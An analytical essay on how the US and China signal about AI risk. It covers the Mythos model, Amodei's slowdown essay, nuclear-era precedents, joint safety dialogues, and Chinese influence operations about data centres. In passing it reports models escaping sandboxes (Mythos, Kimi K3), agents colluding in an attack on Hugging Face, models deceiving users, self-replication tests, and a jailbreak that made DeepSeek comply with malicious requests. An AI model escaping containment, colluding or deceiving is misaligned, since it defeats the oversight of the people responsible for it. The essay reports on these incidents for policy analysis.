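The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* and NDTV Profit's *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi* carried Bloomberg's text, while The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* and The Standard retold the story. All four depend on the same unnamed sources, so together they are hardly stronger evidence than the original. The sources may also have intended the leak as a warning, since they spoke shortly before a planned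 summit and mentioned that China was preparing responses in case Washington took measures against Chinese AI companies.

Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that the concern about Anthropic was part of a broader worry that American AI companies could collect customers' data and share it with the US government or military. In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article in the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen did not claim that anybody had used either model against China.

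### Capability, intent or shared danger

Chen's article is good evidence that Beijing raised its estimate of American capability. A security minister has reason to emphasise threats because they justify his budget, but he could have done so without drawing attention to two American products. His account is also consistent with the British tests and with the unnamed officials' reported fears.

It is less clear that Beijing changed its view of American intent. The reported complaint about access suggests that some officials saw the restriction as a hostile act. But the United States would keep such a model from Chinese users whether it planned to attack China or only feared criminals, and Claude was already officially unavailable in China before Mythos existed. The restriction should therefore have changed an observer's view of American intentions very little. Wu also described a suspicion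 that went well beyond one model.

Chinese officials could come to fear Mythos as a weapon without changing their opinion of American intentions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they thought American hackers could disable 20% of China's vital computer systems and had a 30% chance of doing so in a crisis. The expected loss in a crisis would be 6% of those systems. If Mythos convinced the officials that the hackers could disable 60%, the expected loss would rise to 18%, with the chance of an attack still at 30%.

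The evidence for a change of belief about shared danger is the weakest. Realtid's *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig*, a Swedish report that draws on Reuters, traces the Chinese government's language about loss of control to a safety framework of September 2024. The framework said that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself and seek power. A revised version of September 2025 added that AI could make a sudden leap in intelligence before doing so. Both came out before Mythos. In May 2026, only about a month after the Mythos announcement, China issued guidelines that require developers to be able to detect, block and reverse mistakes by AI agents. Officials had probably been working on them for longer than that.

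Anthropic's account of the escape was the part of the demonstration most relevant to shared danger, but in the public record Chinese officials mainly discussed what someone could do with Mythos. Evidence from a Chinese model came in August, when Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, got past a test sandbox at the AI Security Institute.

### Replicator and DeepSeek R1

Anthropic is a private company, so Mythos was at most partly a message from the US government. The Pentagon's Replicator programme was a deliberate message. On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States would field several thousand cheap autonomous systems, many of them drones, within 18 to 24 months. She presented it as a response to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and soldiers. She also said she wanted Chinese leaders to consider the risks of aggression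 every day and decide against it.

Hicks announced only a plan, but a plan with a number and a deadline gives a rival something to check. Press reports put the number of systems delivered by the August 2025 deadline in the hundreds. The Pentagon had kept some of the chosen models secret, so a Chinese analyst could not count everything. Still, the visible result suggested that the United States was slow at producing cheap drones in quantity.

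In Green and Long's terms, the Pentagon risked little by revealing Replicator, because it planned to buy several kinds of drone and could replace one that China learned to stop. But Replicator meant competing on numbers with a country that already made most of the world's small commercial drones. China had also started its military drone programmes before Hicks spoke, so their later growth is not evidence that she changed Chinese policy.

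DeepSeek's R1 had a much larger effect on American beliefs, although the Chinese government does not seem to have planned it as a signal. DeepSeek released the model's weights on 20 January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well in mathematics and programming as o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. On 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry.

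Anyone could test DeepSeek's R1 model, so its abilities were hard to dispute, but the company's figure for the cost of training was only a claim. DeepSeek reported about $5.6 million for the final training run of V3, the model from which it developed R1. The figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people repeated it as though it were as well tested as R1's abilities.

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, said in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that the Chinese government neither knew nor cared about DeepSeek before V3 and R1. He said it then reprimanded the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, for giving away such a good model, but changed its mind when the rest of the world responded well. This is one commentator's simplified account. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day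 R1 came out, so senior officials were already paying attention. But if Graylin is broadly right, Beijing adopted R1 as a signal after seeing that it worked.

Americans agreed that Chinese companies were closer than they had thought, but disagreed about what to do. Some concluded that export controls on chips had failed, since DeepSeek had succeeded despite them. Graylin adds that the controls forced the company to find more efficient methods. Amodei argued that the controls had become more important. In April 2025 Washington restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. As in Moscow in 1985, people who already wanted different policies could cite the new estimate of the rival's capability to support them.

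### Fear of the sender

A demonstration intended to alarm a rival about AI in general, and so make it more cautious, may instead make the rival more afraid of the government that staged it. The cases mostly support this concern. Soviet leaders saw SDI first as preparation for an American attack, Zhou wanted China to have its own Mythos, and Americans treated R1 mainly as news about China.

In the hacking example, for the expected loss to fall back from 18% to 6%, Chinese officials would have to lower their estimate of the chance of an attack from 30% to 10%. A demonstration of hacking ability gives them no reason to lower that estimate.

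The objection is weaker when the danger clearly does not depend on who owns the system. A government may worry about a model that anyone can download because criminals can use it. The escape of a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 also makes it harder for Beijing to treat the problem as an American one. Even then, the rival may decide it needs more powerful AI to defend itself.

A sender can also demonstrate a capability in a way that gives evidence of its intentions. For example, American laboratories could use their best models to find flaws in software that China depends on, and report them privately to the Chinese companies that maintain it. Project Glasswing already helps China to some extent, because Chinese companies use Linux and can install the repairs. Reporting flaws in Chinese products would be better evidence of American intentions, because American hackers can no longer use a flaw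 once it is repaired. A United States that was preparing an attack would therefore give up more by reporting the flaws than one that was not.

Chinese officials would still wonder whether the Americans had kept the most useful software flaws for themselves. They could partly check this by having China's own models search the same programs. If Chinese engineers kept finding serious flaws that a stronger American model should have caught, the officials would have reason to doubt the offer. American intelligence agencies would probably oppose the offer, since they rely on such flaws to spy on China.

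## Warnings of a shared danger, and joint research

When a government reports flaws in a rival's software, the rival's engineers can check the report on their own machines. They may also be able to check a warning that AI endangers everyone, because it is a claim about how the technology behaves, whoever owns it.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published a test of whether AI models could copy themselves. They took two models that anyone can download, one from the American company Meta and one from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave them tools for running commands on a computer, and told them to replicate. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. Because the researchers told the models to replicate, the results don't show whether they would do so unprompted. But a Chinese official can consider this evidence without having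 to trust an American source.

Other dangers are harder to test abroad. If a danger appears only in models stronger than any the rival has, the rival's scientists will look for it, find nothing, and perhaps conclude that the leader was exaggerating.

### Four conditions for belief

A rival has better reason to believe a warning of shared danger the more fully it meets four conditions:

1. The rival's own scientists can reproduce the evidence.
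2. The sender acts on its own warning.
3. The warning costs the sender something.
4. The sender does not tie the warning to demands that would weaken the rival.

Of these conditions, reproduction adds the most to a message's credibility. If American scientists had repeated a Chinese experiment and got the same result, Beijing's reasons for publishing it would hardly matter. The other conditions matter for the claims that the rival still has to take on trust.

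Acting on a warning often involves a sacrifice, but either can happen without the other. If a company withdraws a dangerous product that nobody was buying, it has acted on its warning but sacrificed nothing. A company that discloses an embarrassing accident sacrifices some of its reputation, even if it changes nothing afterwards.

Attaching a demand to a warning makes it less credible, because the demand gives people who don't believe in the danger a reason to warn of it anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese official is 30% sure that an American speaker sincerely fears AI, and that a sincere speaker would issue a warning 80% of the time. If an insincere one has nothing to gain and would warn only 20% of the time, the warning raises the official's belief to 63%. If the warning comes with a demand that China go without chips, an insincere speaker might issue it 70% of the time,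 and the official's belief rises only to 33%.

### The slowdown essay

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a devoted collective. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He argued that another year or two could now greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that companies let in outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

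Chinese scientists could reproduce some of his evidence. A laboratory in Beijing could link several hundred of its own agents and watch whether they collude, but it could not measure how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, because the company holds those records.

Anthropic took some action on the warning. It immediately committed to giving evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-level access, which Amodei compared to having supervisors work inside banks. By November, Amodei wrote, the evaluators had started work, and he was proposing a law to limit how fast AI could improve itself. The company had also paused some of its riskier training over the summer. But he had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) includes an interview with Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, who predicted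 that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

The sacrifice was modest. Outside evaluators can embarrass a company, but they do not take away its lead, and Amodei did not offer to give that up. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes his condition that any slowdown be "limited by the lead" American companies hold over authoritarian states. Amodei feared that a slowdown beyond that point would let Chinese projects pull ahead and that they might be able to dominate democracies militarily. From Beijing's perspective, he was offering to give up only as much of the lead as America could spare.

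ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If American companies held back their models for longer, Chinese laboratories would have less to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Slowing down may therefore be an even smaller sacrifice, which is good news for Americans who want to do it but makes a slowdown weaker evidence that they are afraid.

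The essay failed the last condition outright. Amodei asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling, and close off remote access to data centres abroad. He also wanted a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. He urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The demands were in line with Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026).

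### The Chinese responses

The Global Times published its editorial on Sunday 13 September. Its editors wrote that the essay seemed to be about global security but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to an Associated Press report in Business Standard. They accused Amodei of wanting to exclude China from AI governance, and called the result a "silent AI Cold War", according to The Straits Times. They also warned that a loss of control would be more likely without China, which shows that they did not dismiss the danger itself.

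The foreign ministry was more guarded. On Monday Guo Jiakun told reporters that all parties should promote "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all", according to the translation in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Xinhua also has him condemning "fear-mongering", which could mean fear of AI, but Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* has "spreading threat narratives", which sounds more like fear of China. The reporter had asked about both the calls for a slowdown and Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security, so it is unclear which fear Guo meant. Either way, he left open whether the Chinese government thought Amodei was right about the agents.

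The commerce ministry may not have been responding to the essay. Stan reported that it was, and took this as a sign that Beijing had confused a private essay with White House policy. But according to the Associated Press, the ministry was responding to an accusation that the FBI and two other American agencies had made a few days before the essay. They had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which the ministry called groundless. If the Associated Press is right, the ministry was answering the US government and had not mistaken the essay for official policy.

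State media then quoted several experts, most of whom attacked Amodei's motives rather than his technical claims. Liu Shaoshan, the robotics researcher who saw a commercial interest in the warning, also said that talk of a Chinese threat served American geopolitics. The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile* quotes his remarks at length. Li Yong, a trade researcher, told Qi that the slowdown was a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, also a trade researcher, blamed zero-sum thinking, saying that Americans assume others will treat them as they would treat others.

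These comments are weak evidence of what Chinese specialists believe, because a state newspaper chose the speakers and, apart from Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who works on AI governance, they mostly study telecoms, robotics or trade. But the suspicion predates these comments, since scholars at Fudan University had already examined the commercial interests behind an essay on AI policy that Amodei published in June.

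Better evidence comes from a personal blog post that no newspaper commissioned. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that AI would probably match his skill at writing low-level code within six months to a year. He compared the industry to an arms race in which everyone was bent on destroying themselves and he had "no choice" but to join. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates the post, which went viral in China. Liu feared a future in which a few companies control the best AI, especially if Anthropic was one of them. He was already worried about the technology, at least for his livelihood and for society, but he could not accept Anthropic as the sender of a warning.

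China Daily also dismissed the source of the message but accepted part of it. The newspaper called the slowdown a coordinated attempt to blunt China's advance and keep investors interested in American AI, and added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Yet it supported the planned safety dialogue between the two governments. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* points out that Chinese standards officials have also warned that AI may go beyond human control.

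### Should Amodei have left out the chips?

Leaving out the chip controls would have made the essay more persuasive in China, but there is a serious case for including them. A country can slow down safely only if it has a large enough lead, and chip controls help to preserve one. Even ChinaTalk's reassuring estimate relies partly on China being short of chips. On this view, leaving the controls out of the warning would have meant asking Americans to take a risk that few would accept.

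Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, offers a different defence. He argues that China will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to bring about a deal that binds both countries. The threat is useful in bargaining because the United States can withdraw it if China agrees. Amodei, by contrast, wanted to keep export controls in place while the two countries cooperated, which gave Beijing little to gain on chips by cooperating.

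He also had little choice but to be candid about chip controls, because Anthropic had been arguing for them for months. A September essay that avoided the subject would have looked evasive to anyone who remembered the May essay, so a warning without demands would have had to come from someone who had never made them.

The essay was a company's statement, not a government's. Shultz objects that the founder of a technology company has no business making diplomatic proposals, particularly ones that inflame relations with the country America most needs to work with on AI safety. Trump attacked Amodei's call to slow down, and in September, as NDTV reports, the White House was still open to selling China H200 chips. It had not punished Chinese companies for distillation or cracked down on smuggling through South-East Asia. Amodei was asking for more than Washington was willing to do, so Beijing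 could learn a good deal about Anthropic from the essay but little about the president. The chip rule of November did restrict access through overseas data centres, as Amodei had wanted. Chinese officials who had read the essay as policy may have felt vindicated, although nothing on the public record shows that the essay caused the rule.

### Nuclear winter

American and Soviet scientists studied a shared danger together in the 1980s. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that fires started by a nuclear war would fill the air with smoke and darken much of the Northern Hemisphere. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues estimated in the journal *Science* that a war of several thousand megatons could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. The cold would spread far beyond the countries under attack. A state that destroyed its enemy in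 a first strike might therefore ruin its own harvests even if nobody fired back.

Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, which left out winds and the warmth of the oceans. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, ran a three-dimensional model that included winds, and they also found severe cooling. That December Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who led the Soviet review of SDI, came to Washington with Aleksandrov and other colleagues for a public forum in the Senate.

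The two sets of results were less independent than they looked. Aleksandrov had worked at American research centres and adapted an American climate model, and the Soviet team took its smoke estimates, which were among the most doubtful numbers in the argument, from the American study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 30% chance that nuclear winter is real, and that a second study would confirm a real danger 90% of the time. If the second study is independent and would confirm a false alarm only 10% of the time, agreement should raise the official's estimate to 79%. If both studies use the same smoke estimates, the second might confirm a false alarm 60% of the time, and agreement should raise the official's estimate only to 39%.

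Some Americans suspected propaganda. In the autumn of 1983 Moscow was campaigning against new American missiles in Europe, and a frightening result about nuclear war suited that campaign. Leon Gouré, an analyst working under a Pentagon contract, argued in 1985 that Soviet scientists had contributed little of their own and that their government was exploiting the American work. Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, claimed that the KGB had invented the idea. This is hard to reconcile with the published record, which begins with Crutzen and Birks and with American research on dust storms on Mars. Sagan had also given American sceptics a reason for doubt by announcing the findings in a Sunday magazine before the paper appeared and concluding that arsenals should shrink drastically. But he wanted both countries to make cuts, so his demand favoured neither.

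Later studies corrected the first ones. In 1985 an international project involving about 300 scientists, including some from both blocs, concluded that a nuclear war could kill more people through hunger than through the explosions. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a better American model and found much milder cooling, though still enough to damage harvests badly. This was one of the most influential corrections, and it counts in the scientists' favour that it came from Americans who took the danger seriously. The question has stayed open, and in 2007 Stenchikov, by then working in the United States, published a study with the American climatologist Alan Robock in which a modern model again produced severe cooling.

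The evidence that nuclear winter changed policy is mostly what leaders said. Reagan told the *New York Times* in February 1985 that reputable scientists thought a nuclear war could wipe out the earth as people knew it. In a 2000 interview, Gorbachev recalled the American and Russian models of nuclear winter and called the knowledge "a great stimulus to us". He was speaking about his own moral motives some 15 years after the events, and he often said similar things about the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. In April 1982, before most people had heard of nuclear winter, Reagan had already said that a nuclear war could not be won. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until about 1986.

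In a March 1985 report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that the effects on climate might be severe, and argued that this strengthened the case for deterrence and for SDI. Joint research had persuaded even the sceptics that the danger might be real, but they used it to support the policy they already had.

### Sharing nuclear safety technology

The United States has also tried to make Soviet weapons safer. In the early 1960s American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described them at a conference in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of them.

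McNaughton's speech met all four conditions fairly well. Soviet engineers could build a lock and see whether it worked. The United States was fitting the locks to its own weapons, and McNaughton had to admit in public that unauthorised use was a real worry. He asked for nothing in return. The speech's effect is less certain. The Soviet Union later used locks of its own, but it may have developed them without the speech, since it had always kept tight control of its warheads, which the KGB guarded for years.

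Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his study of such transfers, *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), that what a state can share depends on how complex the technology is. A state can explain a simple idea in a speech, but a complicated system depends on know-how that engineers never write down, so engineers from both states have to trust each other enough to work side by side.

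Such work became possible after the Soviet Union broke up. In December 1991 Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The Americans supplied armoured blankets and safer railway wagons for moving warheads. The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Arzamas-16, a closed Russian city, made contact in 1992, and from about 1994 they worked together to track nuclear material. Russian scientists could see that the Americans were paying for equipment that did nothing to weaken Russia's deterrent. But by then Russia was short of money and the rivalry had eased, so trust was partly a cause of the cooperation. Russia ended most of the joint work in 2014, after relations collapsed over Ukraine.

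Helping a rival with safety has two drawbacks. It can reveal how one's weapons work, which is reportedly why Washington turned down a Chinese request for help with locks in the 1990s. And a government that trusts its safeguards may feel freer to put its weapons on alert. Both problems are worse with AI, because many techniques that make a model more obedient also make it more useful, including to an army. Methods for testing models, which Bessent spoke of exchanging in November 2026, are closer to McNaughton's speech. Chinese engineers could run a test for escape attempts on their own models without letting any American into the building, though the test would still reveal something about which abilities the Americans had thought to look for.

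### The scientists' dialogues

The nearest AI counterpart to the nuclear winter meetings is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought Western and Chinese scientists together since October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China. Each of the first four meetings ended with a statement.

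| Meeting | What the participants agreed |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Governments should register powerful models, and companies should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines: AI should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers about any of this |
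| Venice, September 2024 | Countries should prepare jointly for AI emergencies and fund research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should show that their systems are safe before deploying them, because models had begun to deceive their users |

The Beijing red lines on self-copying and power-seeking resemble the language of China's national safety framework, which came out six months later. The dialogues may have influenced the framework, since some of the Chinese participants advise their government. But Chinese scientists had been writing about such risks for years, and the framework's drafters could also read the published research.

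The dialogues have mainly produced statements. Unlike the climate modellers, the participants have not set up a joint experiment whose result could surprise them, and they are mostly people who were already worried. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of danger than two laboratories reaching the same result separately. The meetings are better evidence of what Beijing will tolerate, because prominent Chinese scientists could hardly sign such statements repeatedly, twice in China, if the authorities strongly objected.

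### China's safety association

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presented itself in Paris in February 2025, is the Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes that Singer and colleagues described. It is a network whose members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Two of its leading figures, Yao and former deputy foreign minister Fu Ying, have also taken part in the dialogues.

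The association leaves testing to its members. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, which it wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for dangers such as hacking, help with biological weapons and self-replication. It reported that some models needed stronger safeguards but none had crossed its red lines. Anyone with access to the same models can repeat such tests, so this work is more useful to an American sceptic than anything the association has said at a summit.

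### How Washington reads Chinese caution

American sceptics note that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so officials who promise it may be thinking of models that escape or of models that criticise the Communist Party. They also point to the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans wanted to discuss risks and misuse and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions. Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks for the State Department, told NDTV that leaders on both sides have to weigh AI against other issues, such as Iran and rare earths.

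Sceptics can also point to Chinese models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for comparable American models. The Commerce Department also enforces the chip controls, so a Chinese reader may doubt its neutrality, but DeepSeek had published the model, so anyone could check the result.

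Those who take Chinese caution seriously rely on what officials tell each other. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, argued in 2024 that worry about catastrophic risks was spreading from Chinese scientists to the political elite. In July of that year the Communist Party's Central Committee had called for a system to oversee AI safety, in a long decision about the domestic economy. The decision was written mainly for party officials, so it is closer to an index than a diplomat's statements in Geneva are. Shultz notes that Amodei offered no evidence when he implied that people in China do not worry about losing control of AI.

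China's public warnings have the same weakness as Amodei's essay, because Beijing ties them to its own demands. On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech on building a "just and equitable" system of governance. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs outlines the speech in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). Chinese officials generally use such phrases to mean that all countries should have access to the technology and that America should stop withholding it. An American who regards chip controls as essential will hear a request to give up an advantage, much as Chinese readers did in September.

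Chinese companies could do more to persuade Washington than Xi can by speaking. They compete by giving their models away, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. If a company such as Moonshot tested a new model, published the dangerous results and then kept the weights to itself, it would be giving up some popularity to act on a warning that American scientists could at least partly check. American hawks would probably suspect a commercial motive. That suspicion would be reasonable unless the company let outsiders repeat the tests, because Alibaba kept the weights of its largest Qwen model private in 2025 without presenting the decision as a safety measure.

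## Covert influence operations and deception

When Xi calls for AI to stay under human control, Americans can at least consider the source. In a covert influence operation, the state makes its message seem to come from somebody else.

In most covert operations, the message is public and only the sender is secret. A secret message from a known sender is not covert in this sense. Robert Kennedy's promise about the missiles in Turkey was secret, but the Soviet ambassador knew who was making it and could weigh it accordingly.

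### What a hidden sender can achieve

A signal of intent works because the observer connects an act with the state behind it. Suppose a woman in Virginia reads a post saying that data centres are raising electricity bills. She believes a mother in Ohio wrote it, but the author works for a Chinese agency. She may learn something about bills in Ohio, but nothing about China's intentions, however much the agency spent on the post. If somebody exposes the real author, she stops trusting the post and learns that someone in China was willing to deceive her. A government that wants to show restraint or resolve therefore has to put its name to the message.

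A covert operation can still affect an AI race without changing any official's estimate of risk. If enough voters turn against data centres, local councils refuse permits and American companies get their computing power later. Fake accounts can also make an opinion look more common than it is. Ten accounts that seem to belong to ten households look like ten pieces of evidence, even if one office wrote all the posts. Both effects depend on readers not knowing the source.

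### The "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign

On 10 June 2026 OpenAI described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that it had banned. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), users in the first group prompted ChatGPT in Chinese for short comments and comic strips in English, which claimed that AI data centres were raising electricity costs for ordinary families. X accounts that OpenAI considered probably fake then posted them. OpenAI called this the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign.

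The campaign used true news, and its main deception was about who was posting it and why. The operators based some comic strips on a regional newspaper's report about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that several posts linked to genuine news stories about an auction at PJM, a large American grid operator. The price in that auction had hit its cap of $333.44 per megawatt-day, and PJM had still fallen short of its reliability target.

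OpenAI judged that the accounts "likely" originated in China and that the operators were "likely" a social media team at a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. It did not claim that Beijing had ordered the work. Besides its work on data centres, the same group tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad.

The second group, which OpenAI named "Tech and Tariffs", made cartoons of Trump and criticised American trade and technology policy. Its users asked for pictures without Xi in them. OpenAI linked the group to accounts on X that falsely claimed hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. Some of the users' requests used the vocabulary of China's police, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for.

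OpenAI placed the activity in Category One of the Breakout Scale, the lowest of six. Ben Nimmo, who now leads OpenAI's threat investigations, devised the scale in 2020. An operation in Category One stays on one platform and within its own community, while one in Category Six provokes a policy response or a call for violence. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement. Nimmo told reporters that the debate about data centres existed before the operators tried to interfere in it. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* reports that, according to an OpenAI official, this seemed to be the first China-linked operation the company had seen using its models in that debate.

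OpenAI needs data centres and was itself a target of the second campaign, so it had an interest in exposing both. That makes its admission that the campaigns failed more credible, because a company that wanted to blame China for the protests would have preferred to report a larger threat. Its account of their purpose deserves more caution. OpenAI compared the attacks on its reputation with a 2022 campaign in which fake pro-China accounts attacked Lynas, an Australian company that planned to process rare earths in Texas. In both cases the targets worked in industries that China's five-year plans had prioritised. The parallel makes a state purpose plausible, but a contractor could also have chosen a popular American grievance to show its clients that it was active.

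### What X and independent researchers found

On 27 August X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, 200 of which had posted about AI and energy policy. X did not name the accounts or say who ran them.

Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. He called the episode a "non-story", according to Stan. His search covered one hashtag and may have missed some of the 200 accounts, but X has published nothing to suggest that the others got more engagement.

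The announcement also added less to OpenAI's evidence than its date suggests. OpenAI had already listed the hashtag that Linvill searched for, and Renée DiResta, who studied such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, thinks the two companies probably found some of the same accounts. She explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that a platform's technical data may show that accounts operate from China without showing who runs them or whether the government directs them. She wishes X had given outside researchers its data, as Twitter did before Elon Musk bought it.

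Covert influence operations usually fail. In 2022 DiResta and her colleagues examined six networks that targeted the American midterm elections. Twitter had linked three of them to China and three to Iran. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 84% received no likes.

Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, reached a similar conclusion about data centres. According to *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, Graphika analyst Dina Sadek said in June that the company had not yet seen an organised or large campaign it could trace to a foreign actor, and that Americans were leading the conversation. The two exceptions she named were a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that occasionally mentioned American technology companies, and a set of Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that may have existed only to earn money.

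Graphika reported on Chinese networks again on 30 October, shortly before the midterm elections. *The #Americans* describes accounts that posed as American voters and were linked to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China network. Its main findings concern elections and political divisions. Most of the engagement came from within the networks, but the operators had also gained control of an established account with more than 200,000 followers. An operation with that kind of access could reach an audience that the data-centre posts never had.

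The South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026) reports that China's embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with OpenAI's research and opposed "groundless attacks or smears against China". The statement gives an observer almost no information, because a government would deny such a campaign whether or not it had ordered one, and might not know what a provincial contractor was doing. Commentators in the Global Times called the accusation baseless and said OpenAI wanted a scapegoat for America's weak power grid. One of them, Ma Jihua, cited OpenAI's finding that the posts had not spread, but that shows only that the campaign failed.

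### How exposure discredits honest critics

Opposition to data centres in the United States was real and growing. According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points from February and March. That increase represents about 30 million adults, which is too many to be explained by posts that almost nobody saw. Yet several prominent Americans attributed the opposition to China or to foreign money.

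Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR story, and Il Foglio's *What if China were entirely to blame for the data centres?* (2026) name some of them. The table also includes the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a non-profit that speaks for the cryptocurrency industry.

| Who made the charge | What they offered as evidence | Their interest |
|---|---|---|
| Doug Burgum, US interior secretary | A claim that some opposition came from "foreign-sourced dark money" | Belongs to an administration that wants more data centres |
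| Kevin O'Leary, investor | An examination of internet addresses that he said had revealed two "cells" in Utah | Leads a giant data-centre project in Utah |
| Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator | References to Chinese state media, Marxist-leaning non-profits and foreign billionaires | His firm invests in AI companies |
| Bitcoin Policy Institute | State-media articles, tax filings and lists of grants | Campaigns for American computing infrastructure |

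O'Leary's accusation was the most specific, and reporters found evidence against it. He accused the non-profit Alliance for a Better Utah of working for the Chinese government and spoke of millions of dollars from the Communist Party. NPR found that the group's revenue in 2024 was about $200,000, about the same as in other years of the past decade. The group denied the accusation, and O'Leary did not answer NPR's questions.

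Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) offered more evidence, but much of it concerned open activity. It showed that Chinese state outlets had published stories about the effect of data centres on American electricity bills, but they did so under their own names, so readers could discount them. The institute also reported that 12 groups opposed to data centres had received more than $39 million from foreign donors, mostly Swiss, British and Danish. These donations are not evidence of a Chinese operation, though they may be a fair subject for a debate about political funding. The report's other main subject was a group of non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai. *The New York Times* linked the group to Chinese propaganda in 2023, but by the institute's own account, nobody had charged any of the non-profits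 with failing to register as foreign agents. NPR judged that the report contained little direct evidence of a coordinated campaign or of its effects.

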